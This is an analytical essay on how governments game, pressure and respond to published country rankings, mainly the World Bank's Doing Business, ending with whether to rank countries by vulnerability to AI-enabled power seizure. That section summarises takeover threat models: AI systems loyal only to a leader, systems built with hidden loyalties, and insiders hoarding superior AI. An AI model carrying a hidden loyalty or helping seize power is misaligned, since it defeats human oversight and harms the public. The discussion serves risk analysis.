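# How governments game and resist published country risk rankings, and what this means for a ranking of vulnerability to AI-enabled power seizure

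## What country rankings measure and who publishes them

A country ranking is a published list that orders states by a score on some quality or risk, such as how easy it is to run a business, how free the press is, or how likely the government is to repay its debts. One of the best known was Doing Business, an annual report in which the World Bank, a development lender that its member states own, ranked 190 economies by how their regulations treated small and medium-sized firms. On 16 October 2017 the report's managers sent the new edition to the printer with China in 85th place. When the Bank published it on 31 October, China was 78th, the same rank as the year before. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a law firm's report to the Bank's board, traced the difference to three data points that staff had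 changed under pressure from senior management.

The inquiries that followed made the inner workings of Doing Business public, so it is a convenient example of how a ranking is made.

### From raw data to a rank

Most rankings rest on a composite index, a single score that combines several indicators with chosen weights. The organisation that compiles and publishes a ranking is called its producer. The standard manual for building such an index is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the European Commission and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Mazziotta (2024), of Italy's national statistics institute, sets out the procedure in ten steps, from a theoretical framework to the final charts.

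The producer of a ranking first decides what the concept includes. Nobody can observe "ease of doing business" directly, so the World Bank chose ten topics, from starting a company to closing one, and 41 indicators covering them.

The producer then collects data by reading the text of laws, taking official statistics, surveying firms or households, or using expert coding, in which a specialist on a country answers set questions about it and the producer turns the answers into numbers. Doing Business relied on outside contributors. According to *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, an assessment by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, these were mostly lawyers, accountants, freight forwarders and others who deal with regulation on behalf of businesses. Each received a standard scenario, such as getting permits for a warehouse of specified characteristics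 in the country's largest business city. Using the same scenario makes answers from Lima and Nairobi comparable, but the answers provide little information about other buildings or other towns.

According to the World Bank's internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), a team of about 60 staff and consultants then coded the replies, passed them through three layers of review, circulated the draft report around the Bank for comment and published it. About 490,000 data points a year went into the 41 indicators.

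Days, dollars and yes-or-no answers do not add up, so the producer has to put them on a common scale. A usual formula, where low values are good, is

score = 100 × (worst − x) / (worst − best)

where x is the country's value and "worst" and "best" are benchmarks. If registering a company takes 20 days, and the benchmarks are 100 days and 0 days, the country scores 80.

Finally, the producer multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the countries. The weights are a matter of judgement. When the OECD built an index of fiscal advocacy following the Handbook's steps, a group of experts advised it on which variables to use and how much weight to give each. The Independent Evaluation Group calculated that, in Doing Business, measures of time, cost, procedures and documents carried 62.5 percent of the total weight, the presence of legal or institutional features carried 25.6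 percent, and outcomes observable in practice carried 11.9 percent.

A country's rank also depends on how its scores are combined. Suppose country X scores 90 on one indicator and 30 on another, while country Y scores 60 and 58. A simple average puts X first, with 60 to Y's 59. A geometric mean (multiply the two scores and take the square root) gives a lower result when the scores are uneven, so it puts Y first, with 59 to X's 52. Which method is better depends on whether strength in one area really makes up for weakness in another, which is an empirical question.

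The Handbook warns that a composite may hide serious failings in some dimensions, and that the choice of indicators and weights may itself become a political dispute. It also describes an ongoing disagreement between "aggregators", who think a single number captures something real and gets the attention of the press and policy makers, and "non-aggregators", who would publish only the separate indicators because they find the weights arbitrary. The non-aggregators seem right that the weights are partly arbitrary, but a producer can at least show how much this matters by recomputing the ranking under many plausible weightings and reporting how far each country moves.

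### Law on paper and law in practice

A de jure indicator measures what is written in laws or rules, such as whether a statute requires the company registry to decide within five days, while a de facto indicator measures what happens in practice, such as how many days firms waited.

De jure indicators are cheap to compile and easy to check, since anyone can look up the statute. But a legislature can change a statute quickly without making the registry that administers it any faster. De facto indicators come closer to what readers care about, but they depend on knowledgeable people, who may be mistaken, partisan or afraid.

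The World Bank dropped Doing Business in 2021 and replaced it with Business Ready, which collects both de jure and de facto data. According to the World Bank's *General Methodology*, the de jure data come from experts, and the de facto data come from experts and surveys of firms. The World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* (2025) drew on about 5,000 local experts and 58,000 firms in 101 economies, and coverage is due to reach 164 economies by the end of 2026.

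A country's laws and how they work in practice often diverge. azranking.az's *World Bank’s Business Ready 2025 Report highly rates Azerbaijan’s financial services* reports that Azerbaijan scored 94.1 out of 100 for its regulatory framework in finance and 77.5 for operational efficiency, meaning how well things work for firms. Across all 101 economies, the average for operational efficiency is 10 percent below the average for regulatory framework, according to Macedonia2025's *Business Ready (B-READY) 2025*. The gap is in the direction one would expect if some laws go unenforced, but it is not a clean measure of unenforced law because the two pillars measure different things.

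### Why a rank exaggerates

Ranks throw away the distance between countries. Take ten invented countries with scores between 60 and 64, bunched in the middle as real scores often are:

| Country | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 64.0 | 63.2 | 62.6 | 62.3 | 62.1 | 61.9 | 61.7 | 61.5 | 60.8 | 60.0 |
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

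If H gains one point, it overtakes G, F, E and D and rises four places to 4th, while the same gain moves J up only one place, past I. If H's score could be off by one point either way, which would be a modest error for a score based on expert opinion, its true place could be anywhere from 4th to 9th, even if every other score is exact.

China's case is similar. Scroll.in's *Ease of doing business* quotes the Bank's later correction, which lowered China's score from 65.3 to 64.5. That 0.8-point difference changed China's rank by seven places. Machen and colleagues quote a senior Bank official explaining, when a draft ranked China 85th, that the country had "improved in absolute terms" but slipped because countries ranked near it had improved more.

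A big fall in rank can also reflect a big fall in score. *Democratic Backsliding Reaches Western Democracies* (2026), a press release from V-Dem, a Swedish university project that rates democracy worldwide, ranks the United States 51st of 179 countries, down from 20th a year earlier. The US score fell 24 percent. China's seven-place difference in rank came with a difference of about 1 percent in score. Readers who see only the ranks can't tell whether a score changed a little or a lot.

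Some producers sort countries into bands instead. Freedom House's *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026), the latest edition of an annual survey of political rights and civil liberties, scores countries on a 100-point scale and labels them Free, Partly Free or Not Free. The United States lost 3 points in that edition but stayed Free. A small change in score affects a country's label only when the country is near the border between two bands, where a single point can be enough.

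The World Bank has tried dropping ranks. Norman Loayza, who directs the group that produces Business Ready, told Reuters in an interview carried by ThePrint, "We actually don’t even use the word rank in the report." This has had limited success, since anyone can still rank countries by sorting their scores. In January 2026, a Philippine official welcomed his country's position as 53rd of 101, according to The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (2026).

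### Who publishes rankings

Producers differ in whom they depend on, and so in where pressure can reach them.

Intergovernmental bodies answer to the states they rank. The World Bank has money, staff and access that few others can match, but the governments it scores are also its shareholders. While it was preparing the 2017 report, the Bank was asking those shareholders for more capital, and China was uneasy about how the Bank would recalculate ownership shares. The Bank also sells advice to some of these governments. Saudi Arabia had extensive advisory contracts, and a Bank employee told Machen and colleagues that, after a disappointing Saudi result, there were significant efforts to work Doing Business considerations into the contracts.

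Freedom House is a non-profit in Washington funded by grants and donations. No foreign government votes on its budget, but its donors can withdraw their money, and governments are among the largest funders of democracy work. Freedom House reports that European countries have sharply cut their funding for democracy aid abroad and that the US administration cancelled most foreign aid programmes in 2025. Freedom House lowered the United States' score for that same year.

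The V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) Institute is based at the University of Gothenburg, where university posts give its staff some protection. The project still depends on research grants and on country experts, whose judgements it uses to produce its scores. Experts who live under the government they are assessing face risks that staff in Sweden do not share.

Commercial rating firms such as Moody's, S&P and Fitch publish sovereign credit ratings, which are opinions on whether a government will repay its lenders. The firms earn much of their income from the borrowers they rate, including governments, so they have a reason to avoid offending them. But flattering a client could lose the trust of investors, without which the ratings are worthless.

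### Present conditions and future events

Most of these products describe existing conditions. Freedom House's 2026 edition covers 2025, a year in which it found deterioration in 54 countries and improvement in 35. A forecast instead gives the probability of an event within a set period, such as a 5 percent chance of a coup attempt in the next twelve months. V-Dem runs its forecasting as a separate research programme, V-Forecast. Credit ratings are judgements about future default, although they look like grades for present health.

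The distinction between forecasts and ratings matters because events can test a forecast. If a forecaster gives each of 40 countries a 5 percent chance of a coup, about two coups should follow. Ten would show that the forecaster was badly wrong, while one or three would show very little. Later events can't show in the same way that a freedom score of 71 should have been 68, so arguments over ratings tend to be about the producer's methods and motives. Forecasts can also influence what they predict, because investors or soldiers who read one may act on it and make the event more likely.

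### AI-enabled power seizure and a ranking of vulnerability to it

AI-enabled power seizure means one person or a small group taking or entrenching illegitimate control of a state with the help of AI systems. This includes rulers who already hold office, but not broader shifts of power, such as a company growing so rich that it can bypass the state. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* also separates such shifts from "power grabs" over existing institutions. Coups have traditionally needed many human conspirators, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their own models internally, argues that a few people with highly advanced AI could manage without them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers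 could build systems with a hidden loyalty. Or a few insiders could keep for themselves AI that far outclasses everyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design.

A hypothetical vulnerability ranking would publicly rank countries by how exposed they are to such a seizure. Its producer would claim to measure how easily somebody could succeed, given a country's laws, institutions and AI systems, without predicting that anybody will try. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026), which estimates a model of ordinary coups from cross-country data, similarly distinguishes between what makes a coup desirable, what makes it feasible, and people's ability to coordinate. Vulnerability in this sense is mostly about feasibility.

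Some of the safeguards Forethought recommends to governments could be adapted into indicators, though Forethought did not propose them for scoring countries. A de jure indicator could record whether the law forbids any single person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. A de facto indicator could record whether the armed forces actually buy their AI from several independent suppliers.

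Checking the scores would be much harder than choosing the indicators. Hadshar notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, so an index fitted to past coups would rank those countries among the safest. Forethought thinks that established democracies are exposed too, and that a seizure would matter most in whichever country leads in AI. In its 2025 assessment that was the United States, and possibly China later. The producer would be scoring some of the world's most powerful states largely on expert judgement, with no comparable past cases to test the scores against.

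Whether anyone should publish a ranking of countries' vulnerability to AI-enabled power seizure depends on three questions. The first is whether governments can game it by raising their scores without much changing their real exposure. The second is whether governments, funders or rivals can politicise it, either by distorting the scores or by persuading people that somebody has distorted them. The third is how much publication would harm diplomatic relations and endanger contributors, and what it might teach a person who wants to seize power.

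## How a published rank changes what governments do

A government has little reason to game or attack a ranking unless it cares about its place in it. Most organizations that publish rankings can't force governments to care. Freedom House, for example, can't fine them. Many governments still rewrote their business regulations with the World Bank's Doing Business ranking in mind, although the Bank had no explicit mandate over its members' regulations.

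The political scientists Kelley and Simmons (2015) argue in *Politics by Number* that the producer of a ranking influences a government through social pressure, by changing what other people think of that government.

### The theory of social pressure

The process begins when a producer monitors many countries on a regular schedule and publishes the results as a comparison. Because the schedule is regular, officials know that another grade is coming. Wide coverage makes it harder for a government to complain that the producer has singled it out. A column of numbers takes seconds to read, so people who would never read a report on company law can see that their country is 40 places behind its neighbour.

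The pressure on a government comes from people who read the ranking. Voters, business groups and campaigners may demand improvement. Investors may put their money elsewhere, and aid donors may write the score into their own rules. When an indicator covers the work of a single ministry, a low score can also embarrass its minister in front of colleagues at home and abroad.

The government then acts on what it expects these people to do, sometimes before they do anything. A finance minister who believes that investors consult a ranking has a reason to climb it, even if few of them do. So evidence that a ranking doesn't affect investment wouldn't refute the theory. Evidence that governments respond just as strongly when they receive the same assessment in private would be more damaging.

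A government may reform after a bad ranking for more ordinary reasons. It may have learned something useful from the data, a lender may have insisted on changes, or its leader may have already wanted to deregulate and used the ranking as an excuse. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) tested the theory on the Doing Business ranking using press statements, reform records, an experiment on investors and a case study of India.

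### Rank targets and reform committees

The World Bank's staff intended the ranking to make countries compete. In a 2005 paper, they compared it to sport, where "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win." Doshi and colleagues report that within a year of the first rankings, leaders of Algeria, Malawi, Mali and other countries were asking the Bank how to improve their standing, not necessarily their regulations.

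Leaders also set targets for their countries' ranks. In 2006 King Abdullah said he wanted Saudi Arabia in the top 10 by 2010. The Independent Evaluation Group cites a May 2012 decree in which President Vladimir Putin ordered his government to move Russia from 120th place in 2011 to 50th in 2015 and 20th in 2018. President Joko Widodo of Indonesia wanted 40th place and told ministries to draft detailed plans for reaching it. Narendra Modi, who became India's prime minister in 2014, aimed to move the country from 130th to 50th, and later to 30th.

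Doshi and colleagues searched English-language news from 2016 and found 51 stories, covering 26 countries, that cited senior officials on the ranking. In half the countries, officials publicly committed to a specific rank. These officials had all chosen to talk about the ranking, so the figure doesn't measure how many governments ignored it.

Reform may not deliver a promised rank, because a country can improve and still fall in the ranking, as China did in the draft that ranked it 85th. A leader who has promised a rank therefore has a reason to look for other ways to raise it, including putting pressure on the ranking's producer.

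Reform committees turned such promises into routine work. By 2015 more than 50 states had set up or designated a committee that used Doing Business data in planning reforms. In Rwanda, for example, a special unit wrote an action plan every year, a cabinet-level committee oversaw it, and a parliamentary committee could fast-track the necessary laws. Doshi and colleagues compared countries that had committees with those that did not:

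| | With a committee | Without a committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reforms per year, 2007–2014 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Change in rank over the period | up 11 places | down 13 places |
| Places gained per reform | 1.03 | 0.55 |

The two groups were similar in income, growth, type of political regime, World Bank borrowing and starting rank, so none of these is likely to explain the gap. Eagerness to deregulate might explain it, because a keen government would probably both set up a committee and pass more reforms. Doshi and colleagues had no start dates for the committees, so they couldn't check whether reform sped up afterwards.

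The number of places gained per reform is stronger evidence of targeting the ranking than the number of reforms. Eagerness explains why a country makes more reforms, but not so obviously why each one gains nearly twice as many places. Doshi and colleagues infer that governments with committees picked reforms for their effect on the ranking. But these governments may also have made bigger reforms, since the data count reforms without measuring their size. The World Bank made it easier to pick reforms for the ranking by writing memorandums for governments that listed the changes in law and procedure that would raise their scores. The Independent Evaluation Group reviewed ten of these memorandums and found that the recommendations rarely drew on any source other than the ranking.

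### Whether publishing the ranks made a difference

If public comparison itself prompts governments to reform, reform should have sped up when the World Bank began publishing a full ranking in 2006. But the Bank had already put data on its website in 2002 and listed the top twenty countries and the worst performers in 2005, which makes any effect of the full ranking harder to detect.

Doshi and colleagues looked at four measures of how hard it is to start a company: the number of procedures, the days required, the cost, and the minimum capital a founder must pay in. They compared each country with itself over time, controlling for the previous year's value, the size and growth of the economy, regime type and World Bank loans. All four measures improved more from 2006 onwards than before.

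But the measures were already improving. Once Doshi and colleagues allowed for a steady trend, only cost and procedures still showed a break in 2006, and both results are significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 percent. They estimate that costs were about 5 percent lower, and the number of procedures about 2 percent lower, than the trend and the previous year's figure would predict. These gaps would widen for some years because each year's figure builds on the last. They call the effects modest.

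There was no comparison group either, since the ranking covered all the countries at once, so anything else that changed around 2006 could explain the result. One candidate is the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency that started work in 2004 and used some Doing Business measures to decide which countries were eligible for its grants. The result fits the theory, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

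It also does not show that the reforms did any good. Doshi and colleagues say they take no position on the reforms' quality, and compare the problem to teaching to the test in schools. Some reforms may have saved firms trouble, while others changed only the score.

The Independent Evaluation Group studied ten countries and found no case where Doing Business had led a government to act against its own development plans. A more common problem was that the reforms weren't what the country most needed. Rwanda was among the most active reformers, but a 2019 assessment found that low skills, costly energy and expensive transport were more pressing obstacles for its businesses. The committees sometimes proved useful beyond the ranking. Morocco's moved on to problems that Doing Business didn't cover, though Afghanistan's reform agenda never did.

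After the Bank ended Doing Business, the Independent Evaluation Group acknowledged the "powerful motivational effect" of such indicators but advised against making them explicit goals of the Bank's reform projects. That seems right, because a ranking can get a president's attention, but deciding what to fix requires knowing the particular country.

### How investors and voters react

Officials often say that a better rank will bring in investment. Serbia's prime minister, Aleksandar Vucic, gave this reason for wanting a place in the top 30. Countries with good ranks do attract more foreign investment, but investors could be reacting to better regulations in those countries rather than to the rank.

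To isolate the effect of the rank, Doshi and colleagues described an unnamed emerging economy to 150 investment professionals in the United States, about three-quarters of them portfolio managers. Everyone saw the same figures, based on India's: 7 percent growth, 6 percent inflation, 10 percent unemployment and an income of $6,000 per person. One group saw only these figures, a second also learned that the country ranked 30th in Doing Business, and a third learned that it ranked 130th. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to recommend investing there, from 1 to 7.

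Investors who saw a rank of 30 gave ratings about 1.1 points higher than those who saw a rank of 130. Compared with seeing no rank, seeing 130th place lowered the rating by about one point. Seeing 30th place raised it by 0.15 points, which was not statistically significant, but the experiment was small and its data are consistent with a gain of up to about 0.9 points.

The penalty for a bad rank is also less certain than Doshi and colleagues claim. They describe it as significant at the 1 percent level in all four of their tests, but in the test that controls for the investors' experience, strategy and other characteristics, the penalty in their table is 0.6 points with a p-value of 0.096. A gap at least that large would turn up about one time in ten if the rank made no difference.

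Someone who knows only five things about a country will naturally give some weight to the fifth. A fund manager making a real decision has far more information, and Doshi and colleagues say clearly that they haven't shown that better ranks bring in money. This may not matter much for the theory, as long as ministers believe that better ranks do.

Leaders also use ranks in domestic politics. While campaigning for office, Modi blamed India's poor Doing Business rank on the governing Congress party. After he took office, a government department drew up 46 proposals that closely followed the World Bank's indicators. His government then scored India's states on their progress with a 98-point plan, and his finance minister used Bihar's 21st place against its chief minister before a state election. When India rose thirty places to 100th in Doing Business, Modi gave a major speech about it. The opposition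 politician Rahul Gandhi replied that the government should ask Indians whether doing business had become easier for them.

Doshi and colleagues also ran a survey experiment on Indian citizens that held India's rank at 130 and varied China's. People who saw a high rank for China thought it more important to improve India's, which suggests that people care about their country's rank partly because they compare it with a rival's.

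Even so, Doshi and colleagues think that Modi would have been a reformer without the ranking. They think it influenced which reforms he pursued and gave him a way to put pressure on officials. Kelley told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, that leaders can use rankings to pursue their own priorities under the cover of outside pressure. India is therefore good evidence that a ranking can steer a willing government, but we can learn little from it about unwilling ones.

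### Aid that depends on scores

Some donors tie money directly to scores. The Millennium Challenge Corporation gives large grants, called compacts, to poorer countries, and it judges candidates by a scorecard of indicators from outside producers. Under its *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), a country must pass at least 11 of 22 indicators, including personal freedom and either control of corruption or government accountability.

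The pass marks are 25 out of 60 for personal freedom and 17 out of 40 for government accountability, the same scales Freedom House uses for civil liberties and political rights. A country passes most of the other indicators by scoring better than the median for its income group, so about half the countries must fail each of these, however much they all improve.

A government just short of a pass mark has a strong reason to raise its score. But passing doesn't guarantee a grant, because the Millennium Challenge Corporation's board also considers available funds, opportunities for US businesses and "America First" priorities.

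The pass marks can also change. *Millennium Challenge Corporation changes country selection criteria* (Saldinger, 2025) reports that the agency loosened key criteria in its latest scorecards, notably on corruption. Under the 2026 rules, a country can fail on control of corruption and still qualify through government accountability.

The scheme is still running. In December 2025 the board of the Millennium Challenge Corporation (2025) selected one country, Ecuador, as eligible to develop a new compact. The agency's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) requested $609 million while proposing to cancel $385 million of uncommitted money from earlier years. On 31 August 2026 the Millennium Challenge Corporation (2026) issued its report on candidate countries for the next fiscal year.

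### Human trafficking and aid transparency

Studies of other subjects also find that rankings have some influence. The US government's annual *Trafficking in Persons Report* grades other countries' efforts against human trafficking. Kelley and Simmons found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime when the report covered them, and also when it put them on its watch list.

A watch list stigmatises more than an ordinary low rank, because it separates countries that meet a standard from those suspected of failing it. But the producer here is a superpower with other means of persuasion, and it may list countries it is already pressing in private. The outcome is also only the passage of a law, and a country can criminalise trafficking without prosecuting anyone.

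Publish What You Fund, a small British non-profit, has no comparable power. Its Aid Transparency Index rates aid donors on how much they disclose about their work. The 2020 edition rated 47 donors on 35 indicators (Weaver 2020, *The promise*).

*A Race to the Top?* (Honig and Weaver, 2019) evaluated the Aid Transparency Index using statistics. The study also drew on interviews with 465 people involved in aid in seven countries, according to Publish What You Fund's *Does the Aid Transparency Index work?*. Honig and Weaver concluded that the index had significant influence over donors, because it set clear benchmarks and because its producer was independent and worked with donors and outside reviewers to check the ratings. But they also emphasise wide differences in how agencies' scores changed over time, so the index's influence over donors in general is a poor guide to what any one agency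 will do.

### When ranks have moved governments

Doing Business dominated its field, an advantage that few rankings share. Doshi and colleagues compared it with seven similar business rankings and found that it received about 65 percent of the eight rankings' mentions in online media between 2010 and 2017. Where several rankings compete for attention, a government can quote whichever one makes it look best. Kelley raised this possibility in the interview with Knowledge at Wharton and added that some governments ignored even Doing Business.

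The producer also needs credibility with people the government wants to please. Kelley and Simmons note that a Swiss index of competitiveness has more influence than a Russian one would, although Switzerland has little power to coerce other countries. A government that wants nothing from the ranking's readers can ignore the ranking. Doshi and colleagues expect the strongest response from middle-tier emerging economies, which have the most to gain from a business-friendly reputation.

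Probably the most important condition is that the people in power give up little by making the change. A minister can cut a fee or merge two forms before the next edition, and then take the credit. A ruler gives up far more by ceding control of the courts or letting a rival win an election. The studies of Doing Business, trafficking and aid transparency mostly concern changes that don't threaten a government's hold on office, so they are weak evidence that a ranking could lead a ruler to accept limits on his power.

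## How governments raise a score without changing practice

A government can raise its rank without improving what the ranking is supposed to measure. It can pick the reforms that earn the most points for the least effort, pass laws that officials don't apply, or make improvements only in the city that the ranking's producer examines. It can also pressure the people who supply the data, or falsify the data itself. Much of what governments do falls between ordinary politics, such as picking easy reforms, and fraud, such as falsifying data.

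The usual explanation is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The Economist's *How World Bank leaders put pressure on staff* states it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The time needed to register a company may be a fair guide to how officials treat businesses, as long as nobody is trying to change it. Once a president judges ministers by that number, they can lower it without treating businesses better in other ways, which makes it a worse guide.

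### Why the effort goes into law

Economists use the multitask problem, which Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed in 1991, to explain where effort will go, which Goodhart's law doesn't explain. If an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks well, and pay depends heavily on those tasks, the worker neglects the rest. A ranked government is in the worker's position. Its laws are easier to measure than its practice, so it has an incentive to change the laws and neglect the practice.

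Take an invented ranking in which L is the number of points by which a government improves its laws, and P the number by which it improves practice:

score = 0.7L + 0.3P

true benefit = 0.1L + 0.9P

Raising the score for law by one point takes 1 unit of effort, and raising the score for practice by one point takes 4, because redrafting a statute is easier than getting thousands of officials to work differently. The government has 20 units of effort available.

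| Spending | Improvement | Gain in score | Gain in true benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All on law | 20 points of law | 14 | 2 |
| Half on each | 10 of law, 2.5 of practice | 7.75 | 3.25 |
| All on practice | 5 points of practice | 1.5 | 4.5 |

A government that cares only about its score will put all its resources into passing laws. This raises its score over nine times as much as changing practice would, but produces less than half the benefit. The government does this without lying, and the new laws do some good.

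The producer could give law less weight, but the weight would have to drop from 70 percent to below 20 percent before this government switched to practice. If law has weight w, a unit of effort earns w points of score when spent on law and (1 − w)/4 when spent on practice, and these are equal when w is 0.2. The threshold depends on how much more effort it takes to change practice than law, which a producer will rarely know.

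The World Bank's Doing Business ranking gave little weight to practice. Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues (2021), a panel of outside economists who reviewed the ranking, argued in their final report, *Doing Business*, that it contained no de facto measures. Contributors estimated how long a procedure would take a hypothetical firm that followed every rule, and nobody asked real firms how long it had taken them. The Bank's *Dealing with Construction Permits methodology* did make some allowance for practice, counting a step if the law required it and most companies took it.

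### Choosing the cheapest measured reforms

Governments with reform committees seem to have chosen reforms with the ranking in mind, and Russia's case suggests that such reforms may matter little to most firms. Russia rose from 125th in 2010 to 28th in 2019. Shmulyan (2021), in *Manipulation of the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business Index*, attributes a significant part of the rise to two of the ten equally weighted topics, getting electricity and trading across borders. Russia climbed 77 places on the first and 63 on the second between 2012 and 2019. In a 2012 survey by the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, only 2 percent of Russian businesspeople named electricity as their largest obstacle, and 3 percent named cross-border trade. Their most common complaints included corruption, political instability and a shortage of skills, none of which Doing Business covered.

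Shmulyan also points out that fewer companies started up in Russia over this period and more failed, but this is weak evidence about the reforms because Western sanctions and falling oil revenue pushed the country into recession in 2015. The survey comparison, which comes from her master's dissertation, is better evidence. It suggests that Russia rose many places in the ranking through changes that few firms had been waiting for, but it doesn't show that officials chose these topics because they took little effort. Firms that did need an electricity connection may well have got one sooner.

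Gaming is also hard to tell from sensible planning. The Independent Evaluation Group found that India began by simplifying relatively easy areas, such as the procedures for starting a company and paying taxes, and made slower progress on insolvency, property registration and contract enforcement, which involve the courts. A government might have worked in the same order without the ranking.

A surprisingly high rank isn't proof of gaming either. African Business' *World Bank's Doing Business index did not boost growth, says new study* (2023) quotes researchers who thought gaming might explain why Rwanda, at 38th, ranked above the Netherlands, at 42nd. But fDi Intelligence reported that Rwanda came third for operational efficiency in Business Ready, which also surveys firms. However, Whelan and Adhikari found that improvements in Doing Business scores had at least a temporary negative effect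 on GDP, with little evidence of a positive effect in the following years.

### Laws on paper and what firms report

The World Bank's Enterprise Surveys ask managers about their experience, including how long they waited for a permit. *How Business is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2010) compared these answers with the Doing Business figures for over 100 countries. The median official time to get a construction permit was 210 days, while firms reported an average of 59.

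Firms in the same country also reported very different waits. In Ecuador, where starting a business officially took 65 days, a tenth of the 265 firms that had obtained an operating licence reported waiting a day or less, and a tenth reported 60 days or more. Stricter law made little difference to favoured firms. For a firm at the 25th percentile of waiting times, the predicted wait for a construction permit was only 2.7 days longer in a country where the permit officially took 601 days than in one where it took 77. For a firm at the 90th percentile, it was 130 days longer.

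Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015) concluded in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* that the official times did not summarise firms' experience "even modestly well". They think strict rules that are weakly enforced mostly create room for "deals" between firms and officials. African Business' *The real value of the Doing Business reports* (2017) cites their data for Zimbabwe, where a construction permit officially took 566 days but the median firm reported about 30.

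Much of the gap in days could come from differences in method rather than enforcement, because Doing Business asked experts about one standard building project in a large city, while the surveys cover many kinds of firms in more places. Even so, countries with longer official times should tend to have longer reported times, and this pattern is faint. The Independent Evaluation Group found a correlation of 23 percent for construction permits and 10 percent for electricity connections, where 100 percent would be a perfect match. The overall Doing Business score had a correlation of 77 percent with how heavy a burden of regulation managers perceived in a World Economic Forum survey. The score was therefore a reasonable guide to which countries burdened firms more, even though the figures behind it were poor guides to how long firms waited.

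The most important test for gaming is whether firms notice when the official figure improves. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett found that, in countries the World Bank had surveyed more than once, cuts in the official number of days were as likely to come with longer reported waits as with shorter ones. Reported waits can also change while the official figure stays the same. According to Ideas for India's *Doing Business in India*, the official time for a construction permit in Delhi and Mumbai averaged 190 days in both 2014 and 2016, while the time firms reported rose from 31 days to 52.

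The Independent Evaluation Group found that Doing Business often credited a reform when the government issued the law, before officials had put it into effect, so a government could gain places from a law that nobody applied. In one country, which the evaluators don't name, the government had thoroughly streamlined construction permits, but businesses said that approval still required a meeting with an official who expected a bribe. This account of what firms faced is credible, but outsiders can't check it, and it doesn't show what the government intended.

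Many governments pass laws they can't carry out. *Doing business in a deals world* (Kar, Pritchett and colleagues, 2019) describes how states with weak administrations copy foreign "best practice" and fail to implement it. A ranking based on legal texts gives such a government the same credit as one that never meant to apply the law.

### Improving the sampled city or case

The World Bank's Doing Business ranking used data from each country's largest business city. For 11 economies it also used data from the second largest and weighted the two by population, according to *Doing Business 2020*. A national government could therefore improve its country's rank without changing anything in the rest of the country.

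China concentrated on the two cities that Doing Business sampled. According to the Independent Evaluation Group, the Ministry of Finance mobilised senior staff in Beijing and Shanghai from 2017, and the cities drew up reform plans from Doing Business recommendations. The Bank ran a paid advisory project for each city. A national planning agency had begun exploring indicators for use elsewhere, but the evaluators saw no sign yet of formal use.

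This is solid evidence that China concentrated its effort in the cities the Bank measured. It is weaker evidence of gaming, because tens of millions of people live in Beijing and Shanghai and benefit from faster permits there. Governments often try reforms in big cities first, and the evaluators found that India, Russia and Morocco later extended theirs to other regions.

Governments could also exploit the standard scenarios. The scenario for protecting minority investors involved a company listed on the stock exchange, but Alfaro and colleagues point out that most small and medium-sized firms aren't listed. A country could therefore do well on this topic by changing rules that hardly any of its firms would use. *Pumpkins, outliers and the Doing Business illusion*, a newsletter from the European think tank ESI, notes that in 2013 Macedonia ranked 16th for protecting investors and Switzerland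 170th, which helped put Macedonia four places above Switzerland overall. The Bank later corrected the 2013 ranks and put Switzerland ahead. ESI doesn't show that Macedonia wrote its rules with the scenario in mind.

### Georgia's climb

Georgia rose from 112th to 37th in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking in one year, the biggest jump since the report began, according to a World Bank press release (*Doing Business*, 2006). It ranked 7th in the 2020 edition. *When do government performance assessments influence policy behavior* describes a multi-million-dollar advertising campaign that compared Georgia's rank with those of Germany and other countries under the slogan "And the winner is: GEORGIA".

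ESI argues that Georgia's rank was misleading. In 2013 Georgia ranked 8th overall and Germany 21st. Georgia came 1st for registering property, 2nd for construction permits and 3rd for getting credit, but only 54th for getting electricity and 88th for resolving insolvency. The Bank later revised the ranks for that year, putting Georgia 14th, one place below Germany. *Less bureaucracy is good but not good enough*, by the ISET Policy Institute, a Georgian research institute, argues more broadly that until 2014 the index largely ignored or discounted many of the things businesses care about.

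Georgia's uneven results alone aren't evidence of gaming. Germany's were uneven too: it ranked 3rd for getting electricity and 111th for starting a business. The more serious objection is that the topics where Georgia excelled left out much of what makes a country a good place to invest, such as a large market and skilled workers.

Many of Georgia's reforms seem to have been real. The Ministry of Finance of Georgia's *International Rankings of Georgia* lists a cut in the number of taxes from 21 to 6, far fewer licences and permits, and single offices where firms could complete several procedures. The ministry was promoting its own record, but ESI, a critic of the ranking, also accepts that Georgia improved parts of its business climate. In a reply published in ESI's *Debating Doing Business*, the investor Hans Gutbrod gave the country's Doing Business reforms as his only reason for deciding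 to invest there, though this is only one investor's account.

The Bank's later assessment, Business Ready, provides better evidence because it also surveys firms. In the 2024 first edition, which covered 50 economies, Georgia placed third for its regulatory framework and second, behind Singapore, for operational efficiency, according to fDi Intelligence. A country whose reforms existed only on paper would be unlikely to do so well, but these results can't establish how much had changed in practice by 2006. It seems that Georgia did make it easier to do business in the areas Doing Business measured, and that its government then advertised the rank as if it covered much more.

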